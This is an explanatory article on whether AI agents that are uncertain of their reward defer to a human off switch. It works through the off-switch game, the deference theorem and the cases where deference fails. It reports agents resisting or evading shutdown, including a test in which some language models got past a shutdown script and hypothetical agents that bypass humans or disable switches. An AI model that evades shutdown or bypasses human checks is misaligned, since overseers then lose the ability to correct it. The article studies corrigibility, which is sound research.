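# Do agents that are unsure of their reward still defer to humans when their planning is approximate and sampled?

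## What does it mean for an agent to be unsure of its reward and to defer?

Reward uncertainty is an approach to AI safety in which designers build an agent that does not know exactly what it should achieve and treats what people do as evidence about it. One of its main applications is getting agents to let humans switch them off. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves, for a very small game, that an agent unsure of its goal can expect to do better by letting a human decide whether to switch it off. The proof assumes that the agent calculates perfectly. Agents that plan in large environments have to estimate instead, and the proof does not establish whether the result holds for them.

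### Learning what someone wants

A reward is a number that scores what happens, and an agent in this literature picks actions to maximize its expected total reward. Usually a programmer writes the scoring rule and the agent takes it as given. Here the rule depends on a *reward parameter*, θ, which specifies what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the agent does not.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen as its example. A person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and a robot helps without knowing which. The recipe the person wants is the reward parameter. On each turn, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both earn 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

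Suppose the robot starts at even odds between soup and a sandwich. Suppose also, using invented figures, that someone who wants soup reaches first for a tomato six times in ten, and someone who wants a sandwich does so one time in ten, out of distraction. When the person reaches for a tomato, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each recipe by the chance of that act under that recipe, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for soup and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the sandwich. It then rescales the results to sum to one, so the probability of soup becomes 0.30/0.35, or 6/7, about 86%. This updated distribution is called the *posterior*. If the person had reached for meat instead, the posterior would have stayed at even odds, provided both kinds of diner do that equally often.

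The six in ten and the one in ten make up the *human model*, the agent's assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward parameter. This assumption strongly affects what the agent can learn from those choices. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building task with two possible target shapes, in which the robot assumes that the human builds as if alone. One move is the only good one for the shape the human wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves for the other shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, nothing the human can do on the next move raises the probability of the right one above 50%, however rational the robot takes the human to be, and the robot completes the wrong structure. The robot's Bayesian update is correct, but its human model gives the person no way to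 communicate which shape they want.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) generalizes this kind of situation as a game, now more often called an *assistance game*, in which a human and an agent act in the same world. The game specifies the possible states, the actions open to each player, how actions change the state, the possible values of a reward parameter θ, and a discount on later rewards. The starting state and θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the agent's action a_R, and θ.

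Sharing the human's reward means that the agent tries to satisfy the human's tastes, not that it copies them. If a robot watches someone make coffee every morning, its goal should be for that person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

Sharing the reward also gives the human a reason to teach, perhaps by choosing a less efficient action that makes the goal clearer. This complicates the mathematics, because the human's choice then depends on how the agent will interpret it. The problem is simpler if the human's policy is fixed, meaning that a set rule gives the probability of each human action for each state and each θ. The human is then part of the agent's environment, and the agent faces a one-player problem in which θ is an unchanging, hidden part of the state and human actions are noisy evidence about it. Such a problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP).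 *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already modelled computer assistants this way, with the user's goal as the hidden part.

In "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that the agent can behave optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ, without remembering the whole history of play. The posterior then holds everything the agent has learned about what the human wants, so the agent has no other record to correct an error in it.

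### From the shutdown problem to the off-switch game

The off switch came into this literature from an earlier paper, *Corrigibility*, in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what goal to give an agent that has a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to cause or prevent the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal task.

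An obvious design rewards the agent for its normal task until the shutdown button is pressed, and for shutting down after that. Soares and colleagues showed that if the shutdown reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, possibly by doing something alarming. They then examined *utility indifference*, a correction term that adjusts the shutdown reward until being shut down and carrying on are worth exactly the same to the agent. The corrected agent shuts down when the button is pressed, and it will not give up any reward to make a press less likely.

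The corrected agent also won't give up any reward to keep shutdown working. If it writes control software for heavy machinery, and code that halts the machines on command takes even slight extra effort, it will leave that code out. It can also have a reason to shut itself down. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. The agent would like to build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, because its calculation counts only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place those are all heads. This raises the apparent value of the toss from 5 to 10.

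Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read the 2015 result as showing that, at best, one can make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. They wanted an agent that prefers to keep the switch, and they tried to derive that preference from what the agent learns when a human presses it.

Their *off-switch game* is an assistance game with a single round. The agent is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. U serves as the reward parameter, which the human knows but the agent has only a probability distribution over. Being off is worth 0. The agent can *bypass* the human and act at once, switch itself off, or *wait*, which means proposing the action and letting the human approve it or press the switch.

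| Agent's move | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Bypass | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

To *defer* is to choose to wait. Whether that pays depends on the *margin for waiting*,

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, and E is the average over the agent's distribution. The first term is what waiting is worth. The second is the better of bypassing and switching off. The agent defers when Δ is positive.

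In the kitchen example, the margin is positive when the person reliably stops the robot from making the wrong meal. The robot is 6/7 sure that the person wants soup and is about to tip everything into a pot. Suppose this is worth 1 if the person wants soup and −3 if they want a sandwich, since it spoils the ingredients. Bypassing the person is then worth 6/7 − 3/7 = 3/7, about 0.43. If the person stops the robot exactly when it has the wrong meal, waiting is worth 6/7, about 0.86, and the margin is +0.43. If a faulty switch that trips at random half the time replaces the person, waiting is worth half of 0.43, and the margin falls to about −0.21.

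The robot is equally unsure about dinner in both versions, but a press is evidence about θ in only one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in general that if the press is unrelated to U, waiting never beats the better of the other two moves. An agent that can't learn more about its reward can replace its uncertainty with the average reward and behave exactly as before. Uncertainty therefore gives the agent a reason to defer only if the human's choices depend on U. By the deference theorem, if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two moves, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either good or bad.

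The game addresses only part of the 2015 problem. It has no successor agents, and it doesn't resolve an example that Soares and colleagues had already used to argue that uncertainty about goals would not be enough. In their example, an agent must maximise people's inner satisfaction and find out for itself what produces it. Although the agent is uncertain and learns, it would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. The mistake is in the method for learning what people want, which the agent doesn't doubt and the theorem assumes is correct.

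### Waiting, obeying and leaving the switch alone

The game also combines some behaviours that are distinct in practice. It doesn't separate waiting for an answer from obeying it, because an agent that waits and hears "no" is switched off and has no later move in which to ignore the answer. Bypassing covers both cutting the wire to the switch and acting too fast for anyone to reach it.

Waiting differs from obedience because the agent chooses to wait before anyone has given it an order. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines obedience as shutting down with certainty whenever the human requests it, and models the request, the agent's decision to comply and the actual shutdown as separate events. The model can therefore represent an agent that complies but still fails to stop, because it has already created subagents that keep running. Leaving the off switch intact is a third behaviour.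 In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), the agent's objective has one term for waiting and another that penalises any action that changes how likely the switch is to work.

An agent defers when it chooses to put a plan to a human and wait for the verdict, which is different from obeying an order to stop. A delivery robot that never asks before setting off, but stops when someone shouts, obeys without deferring. A robot that disconnects its off switch and then asks permission for every trip defers, in a sense, but is no safer. This difference matters when interpreting experiments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models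 got past the script and went on answering in 88% to 95% of runs. The test shows how models treat a shutdown already on its way, but it provides little evidence about whether they would choose to defer, which is the only thing the deference theorem is about.

### Exact planning and planning by samples

The agent in the theorem plans exactly. For each action it could take, it considers every response the human and the world might make, computes its posterior after each response, finds the best next action from there, and continues to the end, weighting each outcome by its probability. In the off-switch game, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. In the kitchen, the robot and the human each have four possible actions, which makes 16 combinations a turn and about a trillion possible histories over ten turns.

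If the human may also adapt to the agent, the planner has to consider what the human would do under every possible θ. Malik and colleagues point out that the number of options then grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. By their formula, the two-recipe kitchen has 4² × 4 = 64 options per turn, and a ten-recipe kitchen has more than four million. They found a way to remove this exponential growth without losing optimality, but the underlying POMDP is still hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that planning for a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete even when the world behaves predictably, so no known method stays manageable as the problem grows. They note that this is a worst case, since their proof relies on people whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

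Realistic cases can be too large for exact planning. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, where θ is the finished house and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. No computer could list the posterior over that many houses, let alone plan over it exactly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of assistance games that can be solved exactly, but they still describe the general problem as intractable.

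A planner that samples estimates the value of each action from random simulations instead of going through every possibility. In each *simulation*, it draws one θ from its posterior, picks an action, uses the human model to predict how a person with that θ would respond, continues to the end of the episode and records the total reward. The planner repeats this many times and compares the average total reward for each action. Tree search, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues build on, runs more simulations of the actions that look promising.

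An average over a few simulations can miss less likely outcomes. If the robot with the soup pot simulates each move five times, using the same five draws of θ for both moves, there is a 46% chance, (6/7)^5, that every draw is soup. Bypassing and waiting then both score 1 every time, so the estimate shows no advantage to waiting, because that advantage comes entirely from the one case in seven where the person wanted a sandwich. The theorem fixes the sign of Δ for an agent that computes it exactly. A sampled planner acts on an estimate of Δ, and the theorem doesn't limit the size or direction of the estimate's error.

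## Why does an exact planner leave its off switch alone?

An exact planner leaves its off switch alone because a human who always decides correctly can only improve the outcome. The human blocks the action when it would do harm and otherwise lets it proceed. The short proof also shows how large the incentive to defer is, which matters more for planners that can only estimate it.

### The deference theorem, step by step

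The theorem concerns the sign of the margin for waiting, Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a rational human as one who allows every action with U ≥ 0 and stops the rest. An agent that waits for such a human receives U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Bypassing yields U, and switching off yields 0. For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so the expected value of waiting, E[max(U, 0)], is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the better alternative, and Δ can't be negative.

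To see how large Δ is, compare waiting with each alternative separately. Waiting beats bypassing only where U is negative, because there it replaces a loss with 0. It beats switching off only where U is positive. The margin is the smaller of these two advantages:

Δ = min{E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)]}.

Both terms are positive whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and waiting is then strictly the best move. This holds whatever the shape of the agent's belief, even if the belief is inaccurate. The theorem is appealing largely because designers who can't write down what people want would not have to get the agent's beliefs right either, as long as those beliefs allow both possibilities and the human is rational.

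### Two hotel bookings

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through two versions of an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and doesn't know how much she would like it.

In the first version, Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth the average, 10. If Rob asks, Alice says yes when the booking would benefit her and no otherwise. The chance of a yes is 60%, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she says no, Rob gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, a margin of 8 over booking at once.

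In the second version, the range is −10 to 90, and Rob is 90% sure that Alice would want the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but the margin is only 0.5. It comes from the 10% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, in which case asking avoids an average loss of 5.

| Rob's belief about U | Book at once | Ask Alice | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
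| Uniform, −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Uniform, −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

Extending Neth's arithmetic to a uniform belief 100 units wide gives a margin of *a*²/200, where *a* is the worst possible loss and is no greater than 50. Cutting the worst loss from 40 to 10 therefore cuts the margin sixteenfold. If the worst loss were 1, the margin would be 0.005, while booking at once would be worth 49. Rob would still ask, but a very small error in estimating the value of either option could change the choice.

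### The value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to the decision-theory result that free information never has negative expected value. The usual reference for that result is a short 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

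Suppose an agent must pick one of several acts, and can first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Good's theorem states that

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ E[value of act j | Eₖ] ≥ maxⱼ E[value of act j].

The right side is the agent's expected value when it picks one act without observing, and the left side is its expected value when it observes first and then picks the best act for the result. After observing, the agent could still pick the same act every time, so observing first can't lower its expected value. The left side is strictly larger unless one act is best for every possible result.

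In the second hotel example, the observation is Alice's answer. Booking is worth 45 on average after a yes and −5 after a no, so after a no it is better to do nothing, which is worth 0. The left side is therefore 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5 and the right side is 40, so the margin for waiting is 0.5.

Neth points out that the analogy isn't quite exact. Good's agent hears the result and then makes its own choice, whereas an agent that defers is bound by the human's answer. With a rational human this makes no difference, because an agent that heard "no" would conclude that U was negative and stop anyway. But when the human's answers can mislead, an agent may want to hear the answer without being bound by it.

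### Two ways to lose the incentive

As with the faulty switch in the kitchen, the incentive to wait disappears if the agent thinks the human's answer is unrelated to U. If the human approves with a fixed probability *p*, waiting is worth *p* · E[U]. This is (1 − *p*) · E[U] less than the value of bypassing the human when E[U] is positive, and no better than switching off when E[U] is negative.

The approval rate alone doesn't determine whether Rob asks. The rational Alice approves 90% of bookings because 90% of them suit her. If Rob instead models her as approving 90% at random, asking is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, and the margin drops from +0.5 to −4. Rob would see the same approval rate in both cases, but he asks only if he thinks Alice refuses the bookings she would dislike.

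*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) found the same pattern when an adversary was added to the game. The agent defends a system and may ask a human which of two moves to make. If the human flips a coin, asking is at best as good as acting alone. If the human is rational and on the agent's side, uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the agent ask.

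The incentive also disappears if the agent is certain of U. Suppose it is sure that U equals some number *u*, so that waiting is worth π(*u*) · *u*. There are two cases:

- If *u* is positive, the best alternative is to bypass, which is worth *u*. The margin is π(*u*) · *u* − *u* = −(1 − π(*u*)) · *u*, which is zero or negative.
- If *u* is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. The margin is π(*u*) · *u*, which is again zero or negative.

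An agent that is certain of an action's value therefore never gains by waiting, and it is indifferent only if the human is sure to make the right choice. If Rob were certain that the hotel was worth 40 and thought that Alice had one chance in a thousand of refusing by mistake, his margin would be −0.04 and he would book without asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) mentions telling an agent to defer whenever it is indifferent, but that rule covers only exact ties, and here a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake breaks the tie.

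Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result and think it is sometimes the right one. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so they argue that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

### A human who makes mistakes

Most cases fall between a perfect human and a random one. The margin for all of them splits into two parts. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so waiting is worth E[π(U)] · E[U] + Cov(π(U), U). Subtracting the value of the best alternative gives

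Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − |E[U]| · Pr(C),

where C is a *correction*, the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. If the agent expects the action to be good, a correction is a press of the switch. If it expects the action to be bad, a correction is a decision to let it go ahead.

The second term is what the agent would lose if corrections came at random. The covariance is what it gains because they don't. In the second hotel example, the covariance is 40.5 − 0.9 × 40 = 4.5 and the second term is 40 × 0.1 = 4, which leaves a margin of 0.5, much smaller than either quantity. With the random Alice, the covariance is zero, so Rob loses the full 4.

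Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem gives the covariance an explicit form under two further assumptions. They take the agent's belief about U to be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They also take the human to be *noisily rational*, which means more likely to err when less is at stake. Such a human allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

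where a larger β means more noise. As β approaches zero the human becomes rational, and as β grows without limit the human becomes a coin flip. For a normal distribution, the covariance of π(U) with U equals σ² times the average slope of π, so the theorem reads

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow a slightly better action. The first term is large when the agent is very unsure of the action's value (a large σ²) and the human's choice depends strongly on that value (a large slope). The agent defers when this term outweighs the loss from being overruled at random.

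In the limiting case of a perfectly rational human, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0. The first term then becomes σ² times the height of the agent's bell curve at U = 0, which is greater when the decision is more likely to be a close call. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the two terms are 0.242 and 0.159, and the margin is their difference, 0.083.

The table shows what happens as the agent learns and σ shrinks while the mean stays at 1. The figures were calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper. In the last column, the human has β = 0.25 and would allow an action worth −0.25 about 27% of the time and one worth −1 about 2% of the time.

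| Standard deviation σ | Probability that the action is harmful | Δ, rational human | Δ, noisily rational human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | −0.021 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | −0.022 |

With a rational human, the margin stays positive for any σ above zero, as the theorem requires. But halving σ from 1 to 0.5 divides the margin by about 20, and halving σ again divides it by about 2,400. If each observation of the human measures U with a standard deviation of 1, only three observations bring σ from 1 to 0.5, and fifteen in total bring it to 0.25. At that point, the exact planner gains about two millionths of a unit by deferring on an action worth 1. A planner that works from samples would have to detect that difference despite its sampling noise.

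Although the noisy human is a fairly good judge, the agent stops deferring somewhere between σ = 1 and σ = 0.5, where its incentive to defer turns negative. The human is no worse than before, but the agent has so little left to learn that occasional mistaken vetoes lose more reward than correct ones save.

LessWrong's entry on "fully updated deference" makes the same point informally, as an objection to using uncertainty as a safety measure. The objection is that an agent unsure of its goal does better to learn the goal by observing people than to obey them, and once it has finished learning, it has no further reason to defer. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect learning agents to stop deferring in this way if their supervisor is imperfect, and suggest limiting how far the agents can move from their initial beliefs. The objection is correct when the human makes mistakes, but slightly too strong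 when the human is rational, because the agent then keeps some reason to defer as long as it has any doubt.

### Beliefs of any shape

The second theorem assumes a bell curve, and many beliefs don't look like one. Rob's uniform beliefs about the hotel don't. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and they reduce the agent's choice to five numbers:

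- the probability *p* that the action is good
- the average gain *G* if it is good
- the average loss *L* if it is bad
- the probability *r₊* that the human decides correctly about a good action
- the probability *r₋* that the human decides correctly about a bad one.

In these terms, waiting is worth *p* · *r₊* · *G* − (1 − *p*) · (1 − *r₋*) · *L*. It beats bypassing when

(1 − *p*) · *r₋* · *L* > *p* · (1 − *r₊*) · *G*.

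The left side is the harm the human catches, and the right side is the benefit the human wrongly blocks. In the second hotel example, *p* is 0.9, *G* is 45 and *L* is 5. Alice's vetoes can save Rob at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while the good bookings she might block by mistake are worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 in total. Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can therefore outweigh all that her correct refusals save.

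The five-number formula multiplies the chance of a correct decision by the average gain, which is valid only if mistakes are equally likely whether the stakes are large or small. Wängberg and colleagues therefore slightly overstate its scope when they present the five numbers as a complete account for any belief and any pattern of human error. Suppose a good action is worth either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and the human wrongly blocks half of the actions worth 1 and none of those worth 9. The human is then right 75% of the time and the average gain is 5, so the formula gives waiting a value of 3.75. The true value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.75. A noisily rational human also errs mostly when little is at stake, so the formula undervalues waiting for one. The covariance formula doesn't have this problem.

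### The cost of extra uncertainty

If uncertainty makes an agent defer, a designer might want to build in more of it than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this with a simulated designer who programs a robot for a customer they have never met. The designer knows how tastes vary among customers, and the robot gets one noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can keep the robot unsure by making it believe the signal is noisier than it is.

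The robot's incentive to wait for the human grew as the designer made it less certain about its reward. But its usefulness peaked when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and fell as uncertainty increased further. A robot that is too uncertain gives too little weight to what the human has told it, and so makes worse choices. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, which makes sense because the human in this game can reject a proposal but can't suggest a better one, so a robot that has learned too little may keep proposing the wrong thing.

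Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers therefore can't keep adding uncertainty for safety without making the agent less effective. An agent whose uncertainty is accurate will also become more certain as it learns, which shrinks its margin.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee that waiting is never the worse choice depends on the following assumptions.

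1. The agent's only goal is the human's reward. It gets nothing extra from staying on, and being off is worth exactly 0.
2. The human knows U. A weaker condition can be enough when both players see only part of the situation: *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the agent can always defer if everything it observes is a garbled version of what the human observes.
3. The human allows the action exactly when U is zero or more, and the agent's human model reflects this.
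4. The agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Without this, Δ is zero and the agent is merely indifferent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers agents whose set of possible rewards, or whose prior over them, is wrong, and shows that they may not respect a shutdown command.
5. The human's answer is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.
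6. Asking is free. It causes no delay or annoyance, and it doesn't change what the human wants. In the second hotel example, a cost of more than 0.5 would be enough to make Rob book without asking.
7. There is one round. The agent makes one proposal, the human's answer takes effect automatically, and the game ends.
8. The agent maximises expected value. Neth points out that some other decision rules, including ones that give extra weight to the worst case, can lead an agent to turn down free information. Good's theorem further requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.
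9. The agent computes E[max(U, 0)] and E[U] exactly.

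## When does even an exact planner stop deferring?

An exact planner can stop deferring if the human sometimes gives the wrong answer, if it knows something relevant that the human doesn't, or if it can find out what the human wants in some other way. Better planning doesn't prevent these failures, because the agent has updated its beliefs correctly and bypassing the human has the higher expected value in each case.

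### Misleading answers

In the second hotel example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Neth supposes that her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether the right answer is yes or no. Rob might mishear her on a bad line, or she might be lying, deceiving herself about what she wants, or misleading him for strategic reasons.

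If Alice would like the hotel, Rob now gets the average gain of 45 only when her answer is correct. If she would dislike it, he books by mistake with probability ε and loses 5 on average. Asking is therefore worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

The tolerable error rate depends heavily on how confident Rob already is. Neth calculated the middle row of this table, and the same method gives the other two rows.

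| Rob's belief about U | Margin with a reliable Alice | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| Uniform, −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Uniform, −1 to 99 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

In the last row, one misleading answer in about 9,800 is enough to make Rob book without asking. Neth argues more generally that for any error rate above zero, Rob can be confident enough to do this. The figures assume that Alice errs equally often whatever is at stake, so they understate Rob's tolerance for her errors if she errs mostly on close calls.

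Designers could try building an agent that assumes people never mislead it. Neth doubts anyone would deploy such an agent in important work, because many tasks require an accurate understanding of human psychology. His example is Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

### Hearing the human and letting the human decide

If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, asking is worth 39.68, so Rob books at once. This seems to conflict with Good's theorem, which says that free information never lowers expected value. Rob meets the theorem's conditions, including correct updating. Neth argues separately that an agent unsure of its own updating may refuse even free information.

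The conflict disappears because an agent that defers is bound by the answer. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself, that option would be worth 40, the same as booking at once, because he would book whatever she said. After a "no" he would be 84% sure that she disliked the hotel, but he would still book because a 16% chance of gaining 45 outweighs an 84% chance of losing 5.

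The same reasoning applies to any one-round game in which the agent's best guess is to act. Acting and waiting then lead to different outcomes only if the human says no. An exact planner therefore defers only if hearing "no" would make it expect the action to do harm.

One reply is that an agent shouldn't always obey a human who makes mistakes. If Rob's 90% confidence is well founded and Alice misleads him 2% of the time, asking leaves her worse off by 0.32 on average. Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally given his beliefs, and that this looks acceptable if his prior (the belief he started with) is reasonable. But whether Rob should ask now depends on that prior. With the same error rate, he gains about 7.5 by asking if he starts with the range −40 to 60, but loses by asking if he starts with −10 to 90.

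This removes much of the theorem's appeal. If the agent defers only when it has a suitable prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly, which Neth thinks is probably as hard as specifying what people want.

He also considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident in the plan and slightly unsure he would understand people's answers, he may go ahead without asking. High stakes alone would not make Rob more careful. Multiplying every gain and loss in the hotel example by a thousand leaves the threshold at 1.2%, because it depends only on the size of the possible harm relative to the possible benefit.

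Neth accepts that agents might still defer in most cases, but replies that one irreversible mistake could be enough and that misleading signals are common in real life. His argument shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but he doesn't estimate how often it would fail.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

A perfectly rational human can also give the wrong answer because they lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. In one example, about deleting files, an assistant writes code that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The human knows which version is on the computer, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

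| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A human with version 1.0 refuses, because unknown code on that computer is worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 agrees, because unknown code on that computer is worth +2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

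The assistant does better if it asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best the pair can do. When asked about version 1.0 code, the human is always wrong, blocking it on the computer where it would work and allowing it on the computer where it would fail. The best policy therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though both players want the same thing and the human reasons correctly.

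In this example, if the assistant could tell the human which code it had written, the human could make the right choice every time, and the payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. If instead the human can tell the assistant everything, or knows nothing that the assistant doesn't, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant never defers.

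Giving the human more information does not always make the assistant defer more, as a second version of the example shows. The computer now has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is always to ask. The human agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If the human can see the whole number, they also agree on version 1.1, where unknown code is worth +0.5 on average. Agreeing there is right for code B but wrong for code A, so the assistant's best policy is now to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant asks half as often.

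Garber and colleagues found similar effects in other games. In some, the assistant waits less often when it has less information, or when it can send the human more messages but still can't convey everything. If the human doesn't consider what the assistant's decision to ask might reveal, giving the human better information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep the human less informed. These results show that such games exist, but they leave open how often anything similar happens in practice.

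The policies that bypass the human maximize the human's own payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. A policy that avoids shutdown to maximize an incomplete payoff could then be bad for the human. In an adapted version of the game, Nayebi gives the agent a separate term for waiting and ranks it above the task. The agent then defers because of this ranking, rather than because it is uncertain about the reward.

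An agent may also decide not to ask because it expects the human to allow the action anyway. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this and thinks there is only a 30% chance of a hazard. The move is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects it to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would trust the robot to go ahead if it asked. Since asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, the robot takes the item without asking, and the stack may fall.

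The operator would intervene if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34%, or if she and the robot had agreed that it asks only when it has detected a danger. Tong calculates that such an agreement would gain the pair 96 on average over never asking. They need to agree on what a question means, and the robot can't achieve that by planning better on its own. The example depends partly on Tong's rules, which let the robot act or ask but not switch itself off.

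### Learning somewhere else

The deference theorem assumes that the human's answer is the agent's only source of information about U. Suppose, in the first hotel example, Rob could learn exactly how much Alice would like the hotel by reading her old travel reviews. Deciding after reading them would be worth 18, the same as asking a perfectly reliable Alice. If her answers were misleading 10% of the time, asking her would be worth 15.4. Rob would then rather read the reviews, and he would have a reason to disable any switch she might press by mistake before he had finished.

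Switching off also ends the agent's chance to learn more and be useful later, which a one-round game leaves out. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds and lets the agent choose how to respond to the human. In its example, there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The agent proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to switch off. The agent correctly concludes that the action is bad, but it stays on and proposes the other action next, because that one might be good and 99 rounds remain.

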